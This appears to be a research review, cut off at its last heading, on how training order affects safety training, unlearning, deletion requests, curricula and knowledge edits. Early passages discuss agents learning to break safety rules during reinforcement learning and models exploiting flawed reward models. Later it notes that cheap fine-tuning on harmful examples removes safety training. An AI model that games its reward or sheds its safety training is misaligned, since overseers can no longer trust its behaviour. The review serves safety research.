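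An agent that is first trained to follow safety rules can still learn to break them during later reinforcement learning. Training on the rules first might still help, because reinforcement learning can reward only actions that the agent tries. An agent that almost never breaks a rule will rarely earn a reward for breaking one. But if it occasionally breaks a rule and finishes the task, training will make rule-breaking more common unless the reward also penalises it.

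### Why they conflict, and how to test them

Both recommendations are meant to stop a model from gaming its reward. Chang and colleagues put preference training last because they worry about the reward model used in that stage, while Verma, who worries about the reward for completing tasks, puts preference training before the training that uses that reward.

Their methods differ too. In Rufus-Air's preference stage, the model searches for responses that score well, which gives it many chances to find the reward model's weaknesses. DPO on fixed pairs doesn't involve this kind of search. Each order might therefore be right for its own system. Chang and colleagues say their order worked but that they haven't shown it to be the best. Verma argues from costs and risks and doesn't compare the two orders.

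A direct test of order would start with copies of one fine-tuned model and meet the conditions described earlier for a fair test. Half the copies would get preference training followed by reinforcement learning on tasks, and the other half would get the same two stages in reverse. After the last stage, the tester would measure how many tasks each model completed, how often it broke safety rules, and how often it refused harmful and harmless requests. People would also need to judge the answers, since a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model would still get high scores from it.

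If Verma is right, models that get preference training last will still break more rules, because that stage won't fully remove the shortcuts they learned while completing tasks. If Chang and colleagues are right, models that get it first will give worse answers, because later training will have built on the flaws it introduced.

The simplest result would be that each model does best on whatever it learned last. That wouldn't show which order is better, because a developer could get a similar trade-off by making one of the stages longer. The tester should therefore vary the length of the final stage and compare models that complete the same share of tasks. If one order leads to fewer broken rules at every level of task success, it is better for that system. The tester should run the experiment once with DPO and once with a reward model, because the answer may differ.

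### Repeating a short safety stage

A developer can also do safety training early and then repeat a little of it at the end. In 2024 research on chained tuning, models learned a safety task and then a capability task. Repeating the safety task afterward with only 5% of its original data brought safety scores almost back to their earlier level, and accuracy on the capability task fell only slightly.

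For most of the safety tasks, 5% of the data is about 112 examples. The model trained for 100 steps of 128 examples each, so it trained on each example more than 100 times. The repeat therefore needed little data but may still have needed a lot of training. In a separate test with all the safety data, however, extra steps added little.

Zhang and colleagues went further and repaired models by training them for ten passes on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the model refuses. The table compares this with some other ways of protecting a Llama-2 chat model that is trained to write database queries.

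| Method | When it acts | Harmful requests not refused | Score on database queries | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Vaccine (makes safety training more robust) | Before | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa (mixes in safety data) | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| STAR-DSS (adjusts training token by token) | During | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Antidote (removes harmful weights) | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
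| One safety example | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

The single example worked as well as the best alternative and took about a minute. Applying a safety fix after fine-tuning isn't enough by itself, since Antidote is also applied then and did much worse.

The repair also worked on models that someone had deliberately made unsafe. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 95.5% of harmful requests, and the single safety example brought this down to 0%. The same repair took Mistral from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen2.5 from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below their rates before the harmful training. The repair never lowered a score by more than 0.3 points on any of the ordinary tasks that Zhang and colleagues taught these three models.

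One example may be enough because different refusals change the model in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient from a larger set of safety examples. The overlap between their main directions was 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 would mean the directions were the same.

The choice of example matters, though. A Llama-2 model that had been trained on harmful examples still failed to refuse 16.4% of harmful requests after training on one refusal about malware, but 0.3% or less after training on any one of three more general refusals. Using more examples barely improved safety and noticeably lowered scores on the task the model had just learned. A long safety stage at the end could therefore lower task scores more than a short one without making the model much safer.

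The repair may also have made the models more cautious in general, which would be a drawback. The repaired models refused more harmful requests than the original models had, but the experiment's main measures didn't include refusals of harmless requests.

A single refusal is also unlikely to repair every kind of safety training. It can restore a general habit of refusing, but it doesn't show which statements are abusive towards a particular group. A model with biased forgetting would probably need examples about the affected groups, and a developer would have to test the model on each group separately to find out which were affected.

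A short safety stage also does not protect a model from later training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that removed a GPT model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A developer who relies on a short safety stage would have to repeat it and retest the model after every later round of fine-tuning.

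## Does order matter when the fix is a removal?

A developer might need a model to unlearn data because someone has asked the company to delete their records, or because some of the training text turned out to be under copyright.

The result could depend on the order of the original training stages, the order in which deletion requests arrive, and the order of the examples within one request. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three kinds of order in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* and point out that the same pending requests can lead to different final models.

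### Removal by gradient ascent

The simplest method runs training backwards. *Gradient ascent* moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the data the model should forget, known as the *forget set*:

new weights = old weights + η × gradient of the loss on the forget set

The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) measure the average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set. If this difference is no larger than a small tolerance ε, the unlearned model has *retrain equivalence*. Retraining a large language model for every removal request would cost far too much, so most practical methods are *local*, meaning they use only gradients on the forget set (the data to be removed).

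Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because a model that never saw an example may still handle it well. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that a model retrained without a randomly chosen forget set will probably be about as accurate on that set as on ordinary test data. For 1,000 random examples, the chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. A developer who lowers accuracy on those examples far below test accuracy has therefore overshot.

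Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones. Ascent usually either barely changed the classifier or broke it. Some runs that removed only ten random images seemed to work, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which a developer would need a retrained model to identify.

### One removal, two training histories

In the two-weight model, fixing A and then B gave the weights (2.5, 1.5), and fixing B and then A gave (1, 2). Suppose the developer now has to remove A. The target in both cases is (2, 2), where a model trained on B alone would be. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient ascent on A's loss increases the error on A by 10% and does not change w₂.

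If the model learned A first, its error on A is 1.5, and ten steps of ascent raise it to 3.9. The weights end at (4.9, 1.5), much further from the target than they started, and the output for B's input rises from the correct value of 4 to 6.4. If the model learned A last, it has no error on A, so the gradient is zero and ascent does not move the weights from (1, 2).

Yu and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models that learn two datasets in two stages. Each stage finds the weights θ that minimise

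‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²,

where X holds the stage's inputs, y holds the required outputs, and θ_prev is the set of weights left by the previous stage. The second term is a *ridge* penalty, which discourages the weights from moving far. When μ is close to zero, each stage makes the smallest change that fits its data, as the fixes in the two-weight model do.

One model learns the datasets in one order and a second model learns them in the other. Both then go through identical gradient ascent on the same k forget examples. To see what happens to the gap between their weights, subtract one model's update from the other's. The required outputs appear in both updates and cancel, which leaves

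gap after t steps = (I + M)ᵗ × starting gap, where M = (2η/k)FᵀF

and F holds the forget inputs. Multiplying by I + M stretches the part of the gap that lies along the forget inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two-weight model, for example, the gap in w₁ grows by 10% a step and the gap in w₂ stays the same.

The rest of the proof shows that there is something to stretch and that a test would detect it. If the data come from continuous distributions, the chance that the two orders leave no gap at all along the forget inputs is zero. A random test set with at least as many examples as the forget set will also pick the gap up. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is therefore at least

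c(1 + ρ)²ᵗ,

where c and ρ are positive numbers that don't depend on t. If both models were within ε of the retrained model, they could be no more than 4ε apart. Since the difference grows exponentially, it must eventually pass 4ε, and at least one of the models must then have missed the target.

The exponential growth is less serious than it sounds. Squared error has no upper limit, so enough ascent will ruin a linear model however it was trained. The growth formula also applies to any two models that start out different, even if training order didn't cause the difference. And the gap may hardly grow over a handful of steps, so the theorem doesn't show whether order matters in the short runs that developers use.

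### Moving the safety stage

Yu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights, in four stages. The stages taught the models to follow instructions, to recall facts about invented authors, to solve maths problems and to refuse unsafe requests. Across runs, they put the safety stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. Each stage began with a new optimiser and learning-rate schedule.

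The team then made every model unlearn the safety data, their example of a realistic training stage. Without the safety stage, all four versions of a model would have had the same training, so they share the same target, a model retrained without the safety data.

Yu and colleagues tried three local methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SimNPO. NPO makes smaller updates once the unwanted response has become much less likely than it was before unlearning. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. The table shows *forget scores* after one pass through the safety data. The score is the fall in the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rewordings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting.

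| Position of safety stage | Llama 1B, gradient ascent | Llama 1B, NPO | Llama 1B, SimNPO | Llama 8B, gradient ascent | Qwen 14B, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.893 | 1.934 | 1.050 | 14.851 | 0.119 |
| Second | 5.341 | 0.660 | 1.471 | 7.203 | 1.368 |
| Third | 6.346 | 1.215 | 1.465 | 8.217 | 2.704 |
| Last | 0.178 | 0.046 | 0.293 | 2.920 | −0.855 |

Gradient ascent on Llama 1B reduced the typical probability of a refusal by a factor of about 2,700 when safety training had come first, but only about 1.2 when it had come last. Yu and colleagues call this the *recency effect*, meaning that a model is slowest to unlearn what it has just learned. The version trained on safety last had the lowest forget score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. They mention one exception, but their scores show two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models. In Qwen 14B, gradient ascent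 even made refusals more likely when safety training had come last.

One possible reason, based on the two-weight model, is that a model that has just learned to refuse gives refusals a high probability, so its loss on them is low and the gradient is small. That can't be the whole explanation, because some versions of the smaller Llama models started unlearning with nearly identical predictions and still diverged. The learning rate also falls at the end of each stage, which may fit the model especially closely to whatever it learned last. The effect persisted under another common schedule, but that schedule also lowers the rate at the end.

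The result is fairly robust for the smallest Qwen model, on which the team ran most of its checks. The recency effect appeared in that model at every learning rate tested, but in a Llama model it appeared only at the larger rates. Runs with four different random seeds gave similar results for the first few steps of unlearning and then diverged. The team did not repeat the whole experiment for the larger models because it would have been too expensive.

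Two differences may explain the apparent conflict between the recency effect and the experiment on political preferences by Liu, Xu and colleagues, where further training easily reversed preferences that models had acquired late. Those late preferences contradicted earlier ones, and the further training taught the models what to answer instead, whereas gradient ascent only makes the old answer less likely.

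Unlearning also affected other abilities, and the effect depended on the order of training. In Llama 13B and Qwen 14B, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on where safety came in that order. With gradient ascent, Qwen 14B lost 22.5 points when safety had come third and gained 5.9 when it had come first. All four versions of Llama 13B improved.

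Models that forgot less usually kept more of their other knowledge, which makes the safety-last versions look better than they are. At a higher learning rate, though, the safety-last version of the smallest Qwen model forgot most slowly and also lost the most of what it was supposed to keep. Yu and colleagues wanted to show that the versions diverge, so they didn't compare any of these models with a retrained one. The experiment therefore can't show which order gets closest to the target.

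### Forgetting a phrase or forgetting an answer

Training order may also affect how thoroughly a model forgets. Yu and colleagues paired each of 40 unsafe prompts with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the three kinds of response in all six orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the two compliant wordings.

In four of the orders, only the targeted wording became unlikely. The model could still comply in the other wording, so the forgetting was superficial. In the remaining two orders, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. These were the only orders in which the model had learned the targeted wording first. This fits the idea that older material is easier to remove, but the pattern could be a coincidence because there was only one run per order and only 40 prompts.

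A developer who tests only the exact text that someone asked to remove would have passed all six models.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem covers only gradient ascent on linear models, and the evidence for NPO and SimNPO is experimental. Yu and colleagues leave out methods that use the remaining data, methods that change the original training to make later removal easier, and certified methods, which offer formal guarantees but need stronger assumptions or more access to the model and data. They argue that when a model has been trained in several stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: ignoring the training history, using only the forget set, and matching a retrained model.

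The theorem doesn't apply to methods that also use the remaining data, but those methods can still fail. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested one that alternates ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest, and most runs still did almost nothing or broke the classifier. For one forget set, some runs helped without breaking it, but removing 0.2% of the data then took about a quarter as much compute as retraining from scratch.

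Knowing the history can help much more. If safety training came last and the developer kept a copy of the model from just before it, that copy is already the retrained model. The stage that is hardest to remove with gradient ascent is then the easiest to remove by using the saved copy. If safety training came first, the developer would have to go back to the starting model and repeat the other three stages. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues mention a "rewind" method that does have guarantees, but it needs either a lot of storage for earlier versions of the model or a lot of computation.

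### Requests that arrive over time

The order of deletion requests matters much more for some methods than for others. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) tested five orders of the same 30 removals from Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

| Method | Average success | Standard deviation between orders |
|---|---|---|
| SISS | 74.7% | 14.6 points |
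| ReTrack | 85.3% | 9.3 points |
| The paper's own method | 90.7% | 2.8 points |

With SISS, the results of two randomly chosen orders would typically differ by about 16 points, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. The new method's scores for how closely the images resembled the removed ones varied slightly more between orders than those of the two older methods, so it wasn't steadier on every measure.

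A later removal can also partly restore something that an earlier one deleted. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, the smallest of three language models had a loss of 0.05 on a fact about the Eiffel Tower before any editing and 8.91 after that fact was removed. Removing two other facts lowered the loss to 4.85. The probability of the right answer fell from about 95% to 0.01%, then rose to 0.8%. The model was still very far from knowing the fact, but the partial recovery was unintended. A developer who has to prove that data is gone would need to repeat the test after every later removal.

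Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, explicitly require that a model's final behaviour depend only on which removal requests came in, not on their order. Individuals, copyright holders and content moderators can send requests at any time, so a developer can't choose the order. Pan and Wang also require that a new request doesn't undo earlier ones or reduce the model's general ability.

Their system, ICCU, meets the requirement by not changing the model's weights. For each batch of data to forget, it sorts the examples into groups with similar meanings, and a language model writes one refusal rule for each group. ICCU stores each rule with a numerical summary of its group's meaning, and the developer can then discard the examples. When a user's question is close in meaning to a stored group, a language model reads the nearest rules, normally three, and decides whether to refuse.

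ICCU writes the rules for each batch without looking at the other batches, so it ends up with the same rules whatever order the batches arrive in. The cut-off for "close in meaning" is the largest of the values calculated for each batch, which doesn't depend on order either. The main experiments used a fixed order of requests, so the argument for order independence is based on this design.

Pan and Wang tested whether requests interfere with one another. In a series of 20 requests, each covering five invented authors, the refusal rate for any earlier request changed by at most 2 percentage points as new rules were added. The system wrongly refused 2% to 5% of questions about other authors.

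ICCU's order independence holds for whole rounds, but not necessarily for individual requests. Pan and Wang expect developers to collect requests and process them in rounds, and ICCU groups the examples within each round. If a different arrival order put two requests in different rounds, the groups could change, and so could the rules.

A bigger limitation, which Pan and Wang acknowledge, is that the knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the rules can still get at it. ICCU makes the system's refusals independent of order, but it doesn't produce the same model as retraining would. They defend this as a deliberate trade-off, since methods that change the weights also often only suppress knowledge and can do a lot of damage. After three requests to remove hazardous knowledge, gradient ascent had cut a Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test from 74.7%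 to 23.9%, about what guessing would give. With ICCU, the score was 73.3%.

A method can also change the weights and still not depend on order. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a separate small add-on for each request, always starting from the original model, then merges all the add-ons into one joint fix. The results for 50 requests were identical in the original order, in reverse and in a random order. This was almost certain, because the test only shuffled add-ons that were already trained.

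### Which examples to remove first

Within a single request, the developer has all the examples and can choose their order. Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, recommend unlearning the examples the model is most certain about first and the most uncertain ones last. They argue that uncertain examples cause more drift in the weights, so delaying them keeps the early steps stable. Their analysis uses the same second-order reasoning that explains why swapping two fixes changes the result.

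A classifier with a single weight w shows how this could work. It gives the correct label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where x describes the image, and an ascent step lowers w by η(1 − p)x. Let w start at 1 and η be 1. The correct label then starts with a probability of 98% for an image with x = 4 and 62% for one with x = 0.5.

| Order | First step lowers w by | Second step lowers w by | Total |
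|---|---|---|---|
| Certain image first | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Uncertain image first | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The uncertain image has about the same effect in either order. But if it goes first, it lowers the classifier's confidence in the other image, and that image then moves the weight twice as far as it would have if it had gone first. Starting with the uncertain image therefore causes about 28% more drift.

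Less drift could mean less forgetting, and in this example it does, so a fair comparison has to look at both forgetting and the damage to everything else. Kumar and colleagues compared their order, which starts with the most certain examples, with random order on image and text classification, using the same amount of training for each order. They report that their order consistently produced effective forgetting and preserved performance on the remaining data better. With this order, plain gradient ascent also balanced the two better than several other methods that don't use the remaining data.

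Sorting the examples by measures other than uncertainty may also be useful. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* sorted images by uncertainty, loss and gradient size, and order strongly affected the results in all three cases. Sorting pushed the model towards one extreme or the other in the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Random orders gave widely varying results, so a developer who shuffles the forget set and runs gradient ascent once gets a result that depends partly on chance.

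*Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made a similar recommendation earlier. It removes examples starting with those that are hardest to forget, and uses a low loss as the sign that an example is hard to forget. A low loss usually means that the model is confident and correct, so this order is probably close to removing the most certain examples first. The paper reports that removing groups of examples in this order substantially improved leading unlearning methods.

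*CUFG* (2025) recommends going from easy to hard, and also bases difficulty on the model's confidence. If it too counts high confidence as hard, its order is the opposite. Confidence also changes during unlearning, so an order fixed at the start can become outdated. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by recalculating each example's difficulty at regular intervals.

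## Should easy fixes come before hard ones?

Some unlearning methods sort the data by difficulty, though their developers disagree about whether to start with the easy or the hard examples. An older method, *curriculum learning*, also sorts by difficulty and trains a model on easy examples before hard ones. If starting with the easy ones also worked for fixes, a developer could sort a list of known failures by difficulty and fix the easiest first.

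### How a curriculum works

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, describe a curriculum as a choice of scoring function, pacing function and order. The scoring function gives every example a difficulty score, such as an already trained model's loss on that example. The pacing function sets how much of the sorted data the model trains on at each point in training. The order can be easy-first, hard-first or random. For example, training might start with the easiest 20% of the data and add harder examples at a steady rate until the model has all of them 80% of the way through. At the 40% mark, it would be using the easiest 60%.

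In this design, the easy examples stay in use after the hard ones are added. A developer who applies fixes one at a time usually doesn't go back to the earlier ones, so a closer comparison is a *staged* curriculum, which drops each level of difficulty when it moves on to the next.

Fixing easy failures first could help because hard problems often combine steps that easier problems teach separately. Examples with wrong labels also tend to look hard, so a model that starts with easy examples trains on fewer wrong labels early on. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn from a problem only if it sometimes solves it. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has about an 8% chance of containing a right answer. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%.

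The two-weight model, however, favours starting with the hard fix. Suppose difficulty means the size of the weight change that a fix would need on its own. Fix A needs a change of length 1 and fix B a change of about 2.8, so B is harder. Easy-first (A then B) ends about 2.1 away from the joint fix, while hard-first ends only 1 away. More generally, if two compatible fixes to a linear model have one example each and need changes of length a and b on their own, then

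(distance to joint fix if A goes first)² − (distance if B goes first)² = c²(b² − a²),

where c is the cosine of the angle between their inputs. In the example, this is ½ × (8 − 1) = 3.5. The larger fix should therefore go first, and the choice matters more when the inputs overlap more. If easy-first has an advantage, it must come from something that this simple model leaves out.

### Random order as a control

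Bengio and colleagues popularized the approach in their 2009 paper *Curriculum learning*. Later researchers added controls to test whether the order itself caused any benefit. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019) compared easy-first training with hard-first training and with a "random curriculum", which adds examples at the same pace but in random order. The random version is needed because a curriculum changes both the order of the examples and how many are in use at a time.

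Wu and colleagues ran these controls, training more than 25,000 image classifiers. In their main test, they tried 180 pacing functions with each of the three orders. The best of 180 attempts will usually beat the average ordinary run by luck, so they gave ordinary training the same number of chances. They divided 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and took the group with the best average. No curriculum was significantly better than that group, whatever its order. On one of the two datasets, the highest average accuracy came from a random curriculum.

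Easy-first beat both hard-first and ordinary training when training lasted only 352 or 1,760 steps, but it made no difference over 17,600. It also helped when Wu and colleagues deliberately gave 20% to 80% of the images wrong labels. With 20% or 60% wrong labels, the best pacing functions, which set how quickly harder images are added, never added the mislabelled ones. Much of that benefit therefore came from leaving out bad data, which a developer could do without sorting the rest.

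*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tried to separate the effect of data order from that of data selection in language model pretraining. It took three curricula whose performance had peaked before the end of training and retrained models on the data each had used up to its peak, in shuffled order. The shuffled versions beat ordinary training on the full dataset, so selecting the data had helped. The ordered versions did better still, which suggests that order had a separate effect.

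Curricula may mainly affect how quickly a model learns. In an example from *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), training on easy examples first sped up learning but only slightly improved the final result. A faster start matters little to a developer who can train each fix until it works.

### Tests on language models

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) report the clearest null result for post-training in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They trained six models, with 0.6 billion to 9 billion weights, on artificial maths and logic problems whose difficulty they could control exactly. They compared random sampling with easy-first, hard-first and mixed schedules, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every schedule had the same number of updates.

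In one experiment, the models trained on word problems that took one to five steps to solve and were then tested on longer ones. On problems with at least 11 steps, the smallest Llama model scored 3% before reinforcement learning, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard. A larger Llama model reached 87% either way. No schedule had a consistent advantage across the models and tasks. Easy-first training ought to do well in this setting, because the long problems consist of the same steps as the short ones. Mordig and colleagues caution that order might still affect the speed of learning, or matter more in larger models.

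In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that staged training did worse than random mixing in a reinforcement-learning experiment. Their model answered questions about invented stories in which people sell, lend and break things. They made the stories harder by adding either more events to track or more distractions, and gave every schedule the same total training.

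| Source of difficulty | Random mixing's lead over easy-first | Random mixing's lead over hard-first |
|---|---|---|
| More distractions | 3.7 points | 2.0 points |
| More events to track | 6.1 points | 4.3 points |

The easy-first schedule did worst on both measures, and splitting it into six stages instead of three made it worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model forgets some of the previous stage at every switch, then spends part of its training adjusting to the new one. If so, a sequence of fixes should have the same problem in any order. However, they trained a very small model, with 107 million weights, only once per schedule, and they warn against relying on differences of a few points.

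Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. They found that easy tasks were important at the start but had to be phased out later, or the model would overfit to them. They also proved that learning in stages can take fewer examples in total than learning the hard task directly, if the task divides up suitably. Zhu and colleagues object that this study and similar ones did not hold the total training budget fixed, so some of the reported gains could have come from extra training.

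The best direction can also change from one test to another. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 maths problems in different orders. The table shows accuracy when they sorted the problems by the number of reasoning steps. MATH is a harder test than GSM8K.

| Model | Test | Random | Easy-first | Hard-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
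| Gemma (4 billion weights) | GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama (8 billion) | GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemma | MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral | MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama | MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

On GSM8K, hard-first order scored highest with all three models, and its largest lead over random order was 8.4 points, with Llama. On MATH, easy-first scored highest with two models and random order with one. Each test had only 512 questions, so a single GSM8K score has a standard error of about 2 points. Jia and colleagues tried ten difficulty scores in two directions, with three models and five tests. That makes about 300 comparisons with random order, and some would show large gaps by chance. When they sorted the same problems by the complexity of the notation, Llama's GSM8K scores in the two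 directions were only 0.1 points apart.

### Does the hard material help with the easy?

Ding and Ye (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on three tasks, using an easy-first schedule, a random one, and a mixture that replaced half of each easy-first stage with random examples.

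| Task | Easy-first | Mixture | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Maths word problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Writing code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Each schedule won once. Ding and Ye then measured how much a training step on hard examples helps with easy ones, compared with a step on the easy examples themselves. To a first approximation, this *relative transfer* is

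(g_easy · g_hard) / (g_easy · g_easy),

where g_easy and g_hard are the gradients on the two sets of examples. If g_easy is (2, 0) and g_hard is (1, 3), the result is 2/4, so a step on the hard examples helps with the easy ones half as much as direct practice would. A negative result means that the hard examples do damage.

In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept improving the model on easier ones, so it lost little when training no longer included the easy ones. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, where the model needed some easy examples throughout. Three tasks are too few to establish this explanation, but Ding and Ye used it to build a schedule that adjusts the mix during training. That schedule beat all three fixed schedules on every task, with scores of 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%.

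A developer ordering fixes could check how much the gradients of each pair overlap. This overlap gives direct evidence about whether a new fix will damage the ones already in place, while the difficulty of the fix gives little.

Some developers report gains from easy-first training. *mR3* (2025), which describes models that judge other models' answers, tried six orders and adopted easy-first because it scored best on a validation set, so that score probably overstates the benefit. *LLM Complexity* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with three random seeds and got the best average accuracy from an easy-first schedule based on the paper's own measure of difficulty. That schedule beat random sampling and easy-first schedules based on other measures, such as length.

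A planned order may also make training steadier without raising its best result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) sorted examples by similarity instead of difficulty. Random order matched the planned order's best scores at most steps, but its scores varied more from one pass through the data to the next, and after one pass all 15 of the model's designs failed.

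### Sorting edits by difficulty

Curriculum studies mostly order examples of a single skill, but a developer's fixes may be unrelated. For example, learning the capital of one country doesn't prepare a model to learn who runs a company. The experiment in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* is more relevant because it sorts separate factual edits.

The experiment used the first 4,000 edits in CounterFact and measured each one's difficulty by the size of the change MEMIT would make to the original model. It then applied the edits one at a time, using either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, in three orders: the dataset's own, easy to hard, and hard to easy.

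| Editor | Edits so far | Default order | Easy-first | Hard-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 300 | 85.87 | 84.88 | 51.52 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 50.57 | 50.54 | 50.37 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 81.76 | 82.77 | 54.70 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | 52.85 | 50.32 | 50.76 |

A score of 50 here means that the model has collapsed, not that half the edits worked. The score combines reliability, generalisation and locality, each of which depends only on whether the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer or the old one. A model that chose between the two at random would get about 50% on each. The unedited Llama-3 model scores about 12 because it nearly always favours the old answer.

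Both methods collapsed sooner when the hard edits came first. MEMIT had failed by 300 edits and AlphaEdit had nearly failed by 1,500, when both were still working well under the other two orders. Putting the easy edits first had almost no advantage over the default order, finishing 1 point ahead with AlphaEdit and 1 point behind with MEMIT. The experiment is therefore a reason to avoid putting all the hard edits first, but not to sort the whole list from easy to hard.

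The large gaps also come from comparing models that have had different fixes, so they aren't strictly order effects. After 1,500 edits, the hard-first model has received the 1,500 hardest edits and the easy-first model the 1,500 easiest. The models have had the same fixes only after all 4,000 edits, and by then AlphaEdit's scores are within 2.5 points of one another because the model has collapsed in every order. A developer making all 4,000 edits this way would gain almost nothing from choosing the order well, but one who stopped at 1,500 would gain a lot from leaving out the hardest.

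### Why the hard edits did so much damage

Hard edits could score badly simply because they are hard to make. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* gives a different explanation, in which each edit makes the next one larger.

Suppose an edit changes the value stored under key k from v_old to v_new. In the simplest case, where C in ROME's formula is the identity matrix, the size of the weight matrix W changes by

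‖new W‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in W, and ‖v‖² and ‖k‖² are squared lengths. The two-weight model obeys this formula. After fix A, the weights are (1, 0), with a squared size of 1. Fix B has the key (1, 1) and raises the output from 1 to 4, so the new squared size is 1 + (16 − 1)/2 = 8.5, which matches the weights (2.5, 1.5).

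The two-weight model fixes the required outputs in advance, but a real editor searches for v_new by starting from the layer's current output and adding a correction. In the experiments, both the current outputs and the new values grew as W grew, but the new values grew faster. Larger weights therefore led to larger new values, which increased the weights further, so W grew roughly exponentially. For example, if each edit added 0.5% to W's squared size, the squared size would be about 4.5 times as large after 300 edits and about 147 times as large after 1,000.

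This helps explain why hard-first editing fails sooner but reaches the same final result. Hard edits write larger values, so doing them first makes W large early, and every later edit starts from a larger matrix. Doing easier edits first delays this growth but doesn't stop it.

The paper's remedy, *norm anchoring*, rescales every new value to a fixed length before writing it:

v_new ← τ × v_new / ‖v_new‖.

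The length τ comes from 1,000 trial edits on the original model. Anchoring fixes the length of the value. Some editors instead limit the size of the weight change, but a series of limited changes can still make W larger each time. With anchoring, the growth term becomes (τ² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖². If W grows so much that the old value is longer than τ, this term is negative and the next edit makes W smaller.

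| Editor with anchoring | Edits so far | Default order | Easy-first | Hard-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 300 | 90.56 | 90.76 | 90.94 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 80.32 | 78.98 | 68.59 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 86.25 | 84.91 | 87.68 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | 83.44 | 82.01 | 83.76 |

Anchoring nearly closed the early gaps between orders, cutting AlphaEdit's from 28.07 points to 2.77. The same hard edits still came first, but they now scored slightly higher than the easy ones. Most of the original gap must therefore have come from runaway growth, not from the edits being too hard to store.

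Anchoring doesn't seem to achieve this by weakening the edits. When the experimenters made 1,000 edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, anchoring raised the average score from 88.5 to 89.2 with MEMIT and from 88.0 to 89.4 with AlphaEdit. But MEMIT's score fell by 1.2 points on the quarter of edits that anchoring shrank most. Setting τ anywhere from 4.6 to 6.0 changed the score after 4,000 edits by less than a point.

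Growth doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Even with anchoring, hard-first order in MEMIT was about 12 points behind the default order after 1,000 edits. The 1,000 hardest edits may interfere with one another more than a typical 1,000 do, or a single fixed length may work poorly for them.

### When the hardest fix is the most urgent

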